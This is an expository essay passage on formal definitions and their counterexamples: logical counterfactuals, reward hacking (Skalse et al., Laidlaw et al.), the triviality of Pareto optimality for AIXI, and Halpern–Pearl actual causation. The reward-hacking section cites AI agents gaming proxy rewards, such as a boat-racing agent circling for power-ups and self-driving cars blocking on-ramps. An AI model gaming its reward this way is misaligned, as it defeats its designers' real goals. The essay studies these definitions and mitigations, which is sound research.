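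If Altair is right, a correct definition of a logical counterfactual exists, and the intuition that U() = 10 is fallible evidence about it. But his comparison with conjectures is weakest here, because a conjecture's terms are already defined, and the proof-length conjecture lacks its most important definition. In a reply to the essay, a reader objected that computation may be almost unique in how neatly it can be formalized. Many other ideas make sense intuitively, but every attempt to formalize them has failed, and the reader saw no reason to assume that agency is like computation in this respect. Perhaps, then, the everyday question of "what would have happened" has no definite answer for a program that reasons about proofs of its own behaviour.

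Even so, the counterexample showed more than a clash of intuitions. The bounded version removes any doubt about "much shorter", because the gap can be made arbitrarily large. The revived version defined "length of the shortest proof" more precisely, and it also failed. Defenders of the conjecture therefore have to accept that an agent's choice could decide whether arithmetic is consistent, or whether a puzzle has a solution. They can accept that and keep the conjecture, but few people would have agreed to it at the start.

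### What a prover could have found

Eisenstat's derivation is well within reach of software. In *provability logic*, □ means "PA proves that" and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. Let a stand for A() = 1. Given action 1, the payoff is 10 exactly when PA is consistent, so the agent's program becomes

a ↔ □(a → ¬□⊥).

A standard procedure solves such equations, and here the solution is a ↔ □⊥. The agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent, so action 1 implies a payoff of 0. A suitable prover could have derived this immediately from the two programs, but someone would first have needed a reason to try them. Eisenstat built a universe whose payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, which PA itself can't prove.

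Software could also help with that choice by listing small universes and agents, finding the provable payoff of each action, and comparing it with the payoff from replacing the agent's program with that action. In Eisenstat's case the two payoffs are 0 and 10, so the software would flag it. But substitution is also only a candidate definition, and it gives doubtful answers when a second program checks the same facts as the agent. A flagged case would therefore show that two candidates disagree, and a person would still have to decide which, if either, was right.

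## Two definitions that turned out to be trivial

Researchers have proved that two reasonable definitions are trivial. One was meant to identify when an agent can safely optimize an imperfect measure of what its designers want, and the other was meant to identify when no other agent is better overall. Unlike Eisenstat's counterexample, these proofs don't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular case.

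### Unhackable rewards

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train an agent on a *proxy* reward. In one boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for collecting power-ups went round in circles collecting them and ignored the race. This is called *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proposed what they describe as its first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

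The *expected return* of a policy is the average total discounted reward that an agent earns by following it. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy has a higher proxy return than another policy but a lower true return. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, which means that no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The definition covers every pair of policies because training can pass through many policies in an unpredictable order and often stops before it reaches the best one.

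An unhackable pair of reward functions is uninteresting if the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or if one is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues wanted to know whether any other unhackable pairs exist, such as a true reward and a proxy that leaves out some of its details.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

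This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random. One policy cleans only the attic, one day in ten, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives the first policy an average of 0.1 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.1 and 1. That proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable too.

### The proof from visit counts

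Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies include all *stochastic* ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. A stochastic policy chooses actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state.

The proof uses *visit counts*. The visit count of an action in a state is the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, where a visit t steps in the future counts as γ^t. The expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count, so it is a linear function of the visit counts, even though it depends on the policy's probabilities in a more complicated way.

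Skalse and colleagues illustrate their results with the same two-state world that we used to compare search tools, with each state equally likely to be the starting state. Suppose a courier moves between A and B, and γ is 1/2. The true reward is 2 for each trip from A to B and 1 for each trip back. The proxy reward is 1 for each trip from A to B and 0 for each trip back.

| Policy | Trips from A | Trips from B | True return | Proxy return |
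|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle in A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Settle in B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always switch | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Stay in B, leave A one time in four | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The proxy never reverses the true order of the four deterministic policies; it only ties the first two. But the last policy scores higher than settling in A under the proxy and lower under the true reward.

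In this world, the numbers of trips from A and from B determine the other two visit counts, so we can plot each policy as a point on a plane. The stochastic policies fill a kite whose corners are the four deterministic ones.

1. For any non-trivial reward function, policies with equal returns lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel.
2. Choose a policy inside the kite, and draw the line through it for each of the two reward functions.
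3. If the lines cross, they divide the area around the policy into four wedges. In one wedge the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. Some policies lie in that wedge because the chosen policy isn't on the edge, so the pair is hackable.
4. If the lines coincide, the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order or in opposite orders. If the orders are opposite, the pair is hackable, so only equivalent pairs are left.

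With more states and actions, the lines become planes or hyperplanes. The argument still requires that small changes to a policy can move its visit counts in every available direction. They can when the policy gives every action a positive probability, because we can then recover the policy from its visit counts by dividing each action's count by the total for its state.

### Restricting the policies

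The definition remains trivial under two restrictions on the policies. Skalse and colleagues considered only policies whose return is within ε of the best, because terrible policies perhaps shouldn't matter, since a good learning algorithm won't produce them. Separately, they considered only nearly deterministic policies, which give some action a probability of at least δ in every state. The proof still works in both cases because each set contains a policy whose probabilities can all vary slightly without the policy leaving the set.

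Non-trivial cases return when the set of policies is finite, as it is for deterministic policies. To find one, we gradually turn the true reward into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards along the way. Eventually two policies must swap rank, and just before they do, they tie. The first reward function that produces such a tie is unhackable with the true reward but not equivalent to it. In the courier example, we can lower the reward for trips from B until it reaches 0, at which point the policy of always staying ties with the policy of settling in A.

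Skalse and colleagues also wrote software that lists the possible rankings for small examples. In the two-state world, reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the four deterministic policies. If any three policies tie, the fourth ties with them. The courier's proxy already has one tie, so adding a second while keeping the first would make the proxy trivial.

Their theorem about finite sets required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem fails if all the visit counts lie on one line, as they do whenever there are only two policies. In that case, any non-trivial reward ranks one of the two policies above the other, so two such rewards either rank them the same way or are hackable.

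Requiring three policies doesn't fix this. In the courier example, always staying, settling in B, and staying in B while leaving A one time in four all involve no trips from B, so every reward function either ties them or ranks them by the number of trips from A, with either the most or the fewest first. The proof shows that the correct condition is that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. If they do, the trivial rewards separate the true reward from its negative, and every path between the two passes through a trivial reward. Adding this condition is a small but clear case of lemma-incorporation.

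### Judging a proxy against a base policy

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes a similar definition in this way. It calls two models of how the world responds to actions *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Exploitability is also unavoidable for non-trivial, non-equivalent models when all stochastic policies are allowed. The relaxed version counts a reversal only if the two policies' values differ by more than ε under both models. With rewards between 0 and 1, such reversals are impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is less than √(ε/δ), where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities the models give to any event after one step. For example, if δ is 0.0001 and ε is 1, planning is safe in this sense for an effective horizon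 of less than 100 steps.

A tolerance is harder to apply to two reward functions, because they may use different units. In the courier example, no reversal has both differences above about 0.21, so a tolerance of 0.25 would make the pair unhackable. If the proxy gave a reward of 10 per trip instead of 1, the pair would be hackable at the same tolerance, even though the proxy would still rank the policies in the same order.

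In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) changed the criterion instead. They wanted a definition that excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward, and that specifies how far the true return must fall before we call it hacking. For both, they use a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the states and actions the base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if some policy optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy.

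One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when a few self-driving cars are trained to maximize average speed, they block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway can move freely.

Under this definition, some proxies in the courier example are hackable and others aren't. Suppose the base policy stays or switches with equal probability. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.87. The optimal policy for the proxy is to always switch, which has a true return of 3, compared with 1.5 for the base policy, so the proxy isn't hackable. Now suppose the base policy switches nine times in ten, and the proxy is the true reward plus a faulty payment of 3 for each step spent staying in B. The correlation is still about 0.51,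 because the base policy rarely stays. But the optimal policy for the proxy is to settle in B, which lowers the true return from 2.7 to 1, so this proxy is hackable.

The definition also supports a theorem. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. For any policy that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes in the same states,

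true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the policy's visit counts differ from those of the base policy. This suggests penalizing that difference during training. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered the true return below that of the base policy in every one. In a small game about watering tomatoes, it fell from 5.86 to 2.35, while training with the penalty raised it to 9.17. Most of these environments were already known examples of reward hacking, so the tests show that the definition covers familiar cases better than they show that it excludes everything else.

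The new definition loses some of the protection that Skalse and colleagues wanted. Under the courier's original proxy, a policy that always leaves A but leaves B only one time in ten has a proxy return of 0.57, compared with 0.5 for the base policy that switches half the time. But its true return is 1.29, compared with 1.5 for the base policy. Training that stopped there would have lowered the true return, even though the proxy isn't hackable by the new definition.

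*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that we can't tell from hackability in the earlier sense whether the trained policy performs well or badly. Comparing optimal policies with a base policy at least addresses this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses the new definition to prove that its method prevents hacking, which is some evidence that the definition is useful beyond the paper that introduced it.

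### Pareto optimality for AIXI

AIXI is an idealized agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. It gives every computable environment a positive prior weight, which in the standard version is 2^(−K) for an environment whose shortest program is K bits long. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world and chooses actions that maximize its expected discounted reward. No computer can run it, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal behaviour.

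AIXI's optimality is difficult to define because no agent does best in every environment. One environment might give a reward of 1 forever if the agent's first action is left and 0 forever if it is right, while another does the reverse. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses a weaker requirement, *Pareto optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal because it maximizes a weighted average of returns across environments, and a policy that beat it in this way would have a higher average.

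But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy does too. Suppose policy Q does at least as well as policy P everywhere and better somewhere.

1. P and Q must then choose different actions after some history that both could produce.
2. Construct an environment that reproduces this history, then pays 1 forever if the agent takes P's next action and 0 forever otherwise.
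3. P does better than Q in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" for P. It is computable even if P isn't, because its program stores only one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many states, so restricting the class to simple environments that the agent can't fully observe doesn't help. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result to stochastic policies.

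The theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, but an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal too. Even so, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's good properties.

### Priors that can justify almost any policy

A stronger criterion, *balanced Pareto optimality*, requires a policy to have the highest average return across environments when they are weighted by the prior. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, and AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Unlike ordinary Pareto optimality, this criterion ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the prior. The prior depends on the *universal Turing machine*, which is roughly the programming language used to measure the length of each environment's program.

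Leike and Hutter constructed a *dogmatic prior* to show how much this matters. For any computable policy P and a small number ε, say 0.01, they take an ordinary prior and add a large weight on one environment. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows P, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from P. An agent that follows P never sees evidence against this environment, so it continues to give it a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. The expected return from departing is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, and the agent keeps following P as long as the ordinary prior predicts a return above 0.01 from doing so.

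P can be a bad policy. For instance, if P correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence and gets the rest wrong, AIXI with this prior will do the same and score worse than random guessing. For ε = 0.01, the programs for ordinary environments need to be only about seven bits longer than before, so the prior doesn't have to make those environments extremely unlikely.

AIXI with a dogmatic prior can therefore have an intelligence score close to the minimum under the original prior. Conversely, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum under some priors. Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior that makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime. This prior in effect scrambles each action with an unknown coin toss, so the agent's choice doesn't matter.

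Pure prediction is less vulnerable, because changing the universal machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that this constant can still be arbitrarily large.

Leike and Hutter compared several other notions of optimality. The asymptotic ones use the agent's *shortfall*, which is how far its expected reward falls below that of the best policy from the same point.

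| Notion | What it requires | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest average return, weighted by the prior | Depends on the universal machine |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment | No policy qualifies |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall over time goes to zero in every computable environment | An agent can qualify by falling into a trap |

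Weak asymptotic optimality is the only one of these that is neither trivial nor dependent on the prior. AIXI doesn't satisfy it, but BayesExp, an agent that explores more, does. However, BayesExp's exploration includes actions that it expects will greatly reduce its reward. The criterion also doesn't count the damage from an irreversible mistake, because once an agent is in a trap, even the best policy can't achieve much. Leike and Hutter therefore leave the choice of a good criterion open. The weighted average remains in use, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a formal measure of intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound.

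### Restricting the domain or changing the criterion

Both definitions are trivial because they require something to hold for every member of a set so large that some member always violates the requirement. An unhackable proxy must agree with the true reward on every pair of policies, and a policy that dominates another must do at least as well in every environment.

Restricting the set can help, but the restriction must be justified independently. Deterministic policies are a natural class, but many learning algorithms use stochastic policies during training, and a guarantee for deterministic policies doesn't cover those. For AIXI, the finite-state buddy environments rule out the most obvious restriction. Leike and Hutter mention a narrower class in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes and cares enough about the distant future. Even strong asymptotic optimality is achievable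 in that class, but it excludes irreversible mistakes, which are often the ones we worry about most.

Changing the criterion keeps the full set, but someone then has to choose a base policy in one case and a prior in the other. I think this works better for reward hacking, because designers often have an existing policy that they would use if training failed, so it makes sense to ask whether the new one is worse. Nobody has a comparable way to choose a universal machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to find a natural one by studying how easily machines simulate each other, but the distribution sought doesn't exist. If we require a short translation to and from some reference machine, we still have to choose the reference machine.

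### What a solver could have found first

People found both triviality results. Skalse and colleagues wrote software that lists rankings for particular examples, but their general proof doesn't depend on it.

A solver could easily have found small cases of the Pareto optimality result. Suppose an agent lives for two steps, has two actions, and observes only a reward of 0 or 1 after each action. There are 8 deterministic policies and 64 deterministic environments. For each of the 56 ordered pairs of policies, the solver would find an environment in which the first does better than the second. If it also searched for the simplest such environment, it would often return one that rewards the first policy where the two diverge. Someone who saw a few of these would probably guess the general theorem, because the same construction works for longer lifetimes.

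The gap in the theorem about finite sets would have been even easier to find. A solver that started with the smallest sets would check sets of two policies first and find that no non-trivial unhackable pair exists unless the rewards are equivalent. People noticed the gap four years after the theorem appeared.

The theorem about stochastic policies is harder to reach this way, because a finite search could mislead. Suppose a model finder allows only the probabilities 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, which gives 25 policies in the two-state world. It would find that the courier's proxy is hackable, but it would also find other pairs that are unhackable and neither equivalent nor trivial. By the corrected theorem about finite sets, it would find such pairs on every finer grid too. These results would all be correct, but together they would make the definition look useful. The only hint of the theorem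 is that the remaining pairs must get closer and closer to being equivalent as the grid becomes finer.

Numerical optimization would be less misleading. Given two reward functions, it could search the continuous range of policies for a reversal, and it would find one for almost any pair chosen at random. Someone might guess the theorem from those results, but would still have to think of plotting visit counts instead of action probabilities to see why the reversals are always there.

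## Actual causation: three definitions and their counterexamples

Work on causation depends heavily on people's judgements of particular cases, unlike the proofs about hackable rewards and AIXI. For decades, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of when one event causes another, and critics have responded with short stories for which the definitions seem to give the wrong answer.

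*Actual causation* relates one particular event to another. "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim of actual causation, and it could be false even though the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer" is true. We usually hold people responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, and harming someone is roughly causing them to be worse off. Theories of intention in agents also need the notion, because an agent that intends an outcome normally intends its own action to cause it. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of a book by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, describe the ultimate aim as a theory that people can agree to apply in difficult cases in technology, the law and everyday life.

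### Two rocks and one bottle

Under the usual legal test, an event counts as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened *but for* the event. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw fails the test. Yet nearly everyone says her throw, not Billy's, was the cause.

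In 2001, Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition based on *structural equations*. A model consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the others that directly affect it. Factors outside the model, called the *context*, settle everything else. No variable may affect itself through a loop, so the context fixes every value. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and recalculate. (This is the graph surgery that Eisenstat wanted for logical counterfactuals. It is unproblematic here because the equations specify what affects what.)

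For the bottle, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters. The equations are:

- SH = 1 exactly when ST = 1.
- BH = 1 exactly when BT = 1 and SH = 0.
- BS = 1 exactly when SH = 1 or BH = 1.

In the actual situation, BH is 0 and every other variable is 1. If we left out SH and BH and wrote only "BS = 1 when ST = 1 or BT = 1", the two children's throws would have identical roles in the model, and no definition could count one as a cause without counting the other.

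### What changed in 2005 and 2015

Each definition gives conditions under which X = x is a cause of an effect in a given model and context. X may stand for several variables, so several events can jointly form one cause. All three definitions share two of these conditions. The cause and the effect must both have happened, and the cause must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other conditions. Without minimality, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

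The remaining condition is a but-for test, except that before changing X, we may set some other variables, W, to values of our choice. The versions differ in which settings of W they allow.

| Definition | Condition on W |
|---|---|
| 2001 | With W at the chosen values, some change to X removes the effect. If X keeps its actual value, the effect remains, even when we return any of the variables outside W to their actual values. |
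| 2005 | The 2001 condition holds, and the effect also remains if we set only *some* of the variables in W to the chosen values. |
| 2015 | The chosen values must be the *actual* values of W, and some change to X removes the effect. |

The 2015 version does not separately require that the effect still occur when X keeps its actual value, because the variables in W also keep theirs and so nothing changes.

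All three definitions count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle shattering, and not Billy's. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, we can suppose that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't. If we instead suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw. But these definitions also require the bottle to shatter when Billy throws and BH is set back to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't. Under the 2015 definition, we can't suppose that Billy doesn't throw, because he did. We can hold BH at 0, since his rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle, so her throw is a cause. Changing Billy's throw makes no difference, because Suzy's rock still hits.

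### The loaded gun

In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample to the 2001 definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. D = 1 represents the prisoner's death, so D = 1 exactly when A = B = 1 or C = 1. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own.

C obviously caused the death, not A, since nobody fired the gun that A loaded. But suppose we choose W = {B, C} and set B to 1 and C to 0.

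| Situation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen values, and A doesn't load | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen values, and A loads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only C takes its chosen value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A changes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows satisfy the 2001 condition, so A's loading of the gun counts as a cause under that definition. The 2005 definition also requires the prisoner to die when only C takes its chosen value, but in the fourth row he lives. No other choice of W meets the 2005 requirements, because A's action matters only if B shoots and C doesn't, so A's loading is not a cause under that definition. It is not a cause under the 2015 definition either, because the last row shows that the prisoner dies whatever A does when B and C act as they actually did.

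The 2005 clause looks a lot like monster-barring, since Halpern and Pearl added it to deal with this example. In its favour, the clause requires the effect to remain for every subset of W, just as the 2001 definition already did for every subset of the variables outside W. But under the revised definition, a cause can consist of more than one event. Proofs about how hard causes are to compute rely on every cause being a single event, which is true under the 2001 definition. Halpern and Pearl claimed that it was also true under the revised one, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) later showed that it isn't.

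### From the 2005 definition to the 2015 one

One later counterexample concerns a lamp with three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on when at least two switches match. Suppose switch A is at 1 while B and C are both at −1. A's position seems irrelevant to the lamp being on. But if we move B to 1, the lamp stays on only because A matches B, so A's position is a cause under the 2005 definition.

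Another counterexample came from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, only the 17 votes for the winner are causes of the victory. Now add a third candidate, who gets no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the count would have been 9–2–8, and moving one vote from the second candidate to the third would have produced a tie. Under the same definitions, the two votes for the second candidate therefore become causes of the winner's victory.

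A third kind of case shows that no definition of this type, which uses only the equations and values, can match all of people's judgements about causes. In one story, a forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match, and both happen. In another, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and the man's bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote. The man survives if the coffee contains no poison or does contain the antidote, and both are true. Apart from the names, the equations and values in the two stories are identical. Yet people readily call the lightning a cause of the fire, and most deny that the antidote was a cause of the man's survival.

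From examples like this, Halpern concluded in 2008 that there must be more to causation than structural equations, so he added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. In a later version of this idea, a contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened, which stops us from supposing that the assassin used the poison. Adding variables to the model removed other counterexamples. But in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) writes that these repairs "do not always seem so satisfactory".

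His new definition started from an observation about how people argue. To explain why Suzy was the cause and not Billy, we point out that her rock hit the bottle and his didn't. We appeal to what actually happened, so the definition should allow only actual values. This general restriction removes the lamp and election counterexamples as well as the loaded gun, and it replaces the most complicated part of the earlier definitions with a shorter condition.

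The drawback is that this definition treats overdetermined events differently. In the forest example, changing only the lightning doesn't prevent the fire while the match keeps its actual value, and the same is true with the roles reversed, so neither is a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, and each is *part* of it. The antidote and the assassin's change of heart must also jointly be a cause, because the equations are the same. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable but grants that intuitions may differ.

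### A vote on a ranch

One case is still a problem for the 2015 definition. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay by the campfire (0) or go on a round-up (1). If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first person disagrees with them, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes.

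| Votes changed | Votes | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 1 0 0 0 | First two agree | 1 |
| First | 0 1 0 0 0 | Majority | 0 |
| Second | 1 0 0 0 0 | First against the other four | 1 |
| Third | 1 1 1 0 0 | First two agree | 1 |
| Second and third | 1 0 1 0 0 | Majority | 0 |

Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes are both causes. Under the 2015 definition, the first vote is a cause and the second isn't, although the round-up won because those two people agreed. Worse, the second and third votes are jointly a cause (last row), so a vote *against* the round-up is part of a cause of the round-up. The 2005 definition does no better, since it makes all five votes causes.

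He keeps the definition and changes the model by adding variables that record which of the three rules produced the result. The rule about the first person standing alone didn't apply, so we may hold it inactive. Changing the second vote then leaves the decision to the majority, and they stay by the fire. In this richer model, each of the first two votes is a cause, and the other three are not even parts of a cause.

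Lakatos would call this use of extra variables monster-adjustment, like counting a star-polyhedron's visible triangles as its faces instead of its star-pentagons. The move can be legitimate. The journal version of *Causes and Explanations* states that a claim of causation is relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different verdicts. Halpern argues that if the mechanism appears in the model, we evidently care about it. But without an independent standard for good models, a defender who may always add variables can rescue almost any verdict. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) ask what makes a model appropriate.

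Researchers still disagree about this family of definitions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) restates one such definition so that it also applies to models without structural equations, while *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) argues that none of the Halpern–Pearl versions it reviews should be *the* definition of actual causation.

### Computing the verdicts

The models in the literature have a handful of variables with two or three values each, so a program can determine what these definitions imply about a story by trying every W and every change to X.

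The definitions differ in how much computation they require. A problem is in the class NP if a correct "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Under the 2015 definition, when the candidate cause is a single event, the certificate is W and the new value of X, and checking it means solving the equations once. The earlier definitions also require the effect to remain for every subset of certain variables, so even a correct certificate is hard to check. To test minimality, a program must also show that no smaller cause exists.

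| Definition | Difficulty of deciding whether something is a cause |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete ("some choice works against every subset") |
| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete (a question like that, plus minimality) |
| 2015 | NP-complete for one event, D₁ᴾ-complete in general (an NP question, plus minimality) |

"Complete" means as hard as anything in its class, so all of these probably take exponential time in the worst case. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the result for the 2001 definition, and Halpern proved those for the 2015 definition.

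*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first algorithm that provably finds every actual cause of an event, and nothing else, under the 2015 definition. Complete lists matter because measures of responsibility, blame and harm combine all the causes of an outcome. The algorithm works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values would produce the opposite outcome. It then checks which candidate causes, if changed, could lead to one of those combinations while the context and the held variables keep their actual values. In the bottle example, it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

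In the worst case, a search must consider changing, holding fixed or leaving alone each variable upstream of the outcome, so 14 upstream variables give 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, possibilities. Woydt and colleagues tested random models with 3 to 15 true-or-false variables. An earlier tool by Amjad Ibrahim and Alexander Pretschner uses satisfiability solving and finds only one smallest cause. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) describes a method that gives approximate answers, with a precision the user can adjust.

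These experiments compare algorithms for one definition. To compare definitions, we have to run several of them on the same models and list the disagreements, which we can do by hand for very small models. Suppose three factors, each 0 or 1, directly determine an outcome, as in the loaded-gun story. There are 256 possible rules with eight contexts each, which reduce to 128 cases if we ignore differences that come only from which value we label 0. In eight of these cases, a given factor is a cause by itself under the 2001 definition but not under the 2005 one. The loaded gun is one of the eight, so an exhaustive search would have found it in 2001.

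In all 128 cases of the same enumeration, a factor is a cause by itself under the 2005 definition exactly when it is at least part of a cause under the 2015 definition. There is a short proof that this holds for any number of two-valued factors that act directly on the outcome.

1. Suppose A is a cause under the 2005 definition. Then reversing A together with some other factors removes the outcome, but reversing any of those others without A does not.
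2. From A and those other factors, choose a group whose reversal removes the outcome and which contains no smaller group that does so.
3. By line 1, this group includes A. It is minimal, so it is a cause under the 2015 definition, and A is part of it.

Conversely, Halpern proved that in all models, any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 definition. So in simple models of this kind, the 2015 change only relabelled some causes as parts of causes. This is why all five votes in the ranch example are causes under the 2005 definition and parts of causes under the 2015 definition. The equivalence can fail when factors have three values. In the lamp example, switch A's position is a cause under the 2005 definition but not part of one under the 2015 definition.

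### The stone soup objection

The ranch story comes from Clark Glymour, David Danks and colleagues (2010), whose *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* attacks the whole practice of testing definitions by cases. They object that the possible cases vastly outnumber those anyone has examined, so agreement with the familiar examples is very little evidence that a definition is right.

If n two-valued factors directly determine a two-valued outcome, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ − 1 cases, counting cases that differ only in labelling as one.

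| Factors | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 |

The ranch vote is one of about two billion cases with five factors. Judging them all at one per second would take a person 68 years, and the table still leaves out every model with intermediate variables, including the bottle example.

The objection weakens confirmation much more than refutation. The loaded-gun example alone caused trouble for the 2001 definition, no matter how many other cases were unexamined. But if a definition survives a few dozen stories, most of them variations on earlier ones, that is little evidence about how it handles models with five or six factors. Halpern seems to accept part of this. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the "right" one, and that the best we can hope for is to show that it is useful.

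*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) derives a definition from the role that claims of actual causation could play in learning a causal model, where they can refute hypotheses about what affects what. It still accepts that any candidate definition must give defensible verdicts across the enormous variety of examples in the literature, and it checks its own against the Suzy and Billy example.

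Enumeration is a more direct reply, because a program can cover all 32,768 cases with four factors and show people only those on which two definitions disagree. A pattern in the results may also suggest a proof that covers every size, as it did above. But the program can't supply the correct verdicts, so reliable judgements are still scarce. The eight disagreements between the 2001 and 2005 definitions are only formulas until someone attaches a story, and the forest and antidote examples show that people judge the same formula differently in different stories.

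### When a theory should outweigh an intuition

Perhaps those judgements deserve less authority anyway. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues for this view using the theory that knowledge is justified true belief as an example. Most philosophers abandoned that theory because of *Gettier cases*, in which a belief is justified but true only by luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. People have a strong intuition that this isn't knowledge. Weatherson replies that intuitions about how to apply a concept can be wrong, just as intuitions about logic, probability and morality often are. It once seemed obvious that whales were fish, but we now count that as a mistake because grouping whales with mammals picks out a more important similarity.

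Weatherson proposes four tests for a theory. It should have few counterexamples, have no unacceptable general consequences, connect theoretically significant notions, and be simple. A theory that contradicted nearly all our intuitions would be false, but not all intuitions count equally. A weak intuition counts for less than a strong one, an obscure or fantastic case may count for less than an ordinary one, and an intuition does less damage to a theory if we can explain why people have it. Weatherson thinks a simple theory that fails the first test can still be correct if its rivals do worse on the rest. He says that in work on causation, people almost always reject the theory when it conflicts with an intuition.

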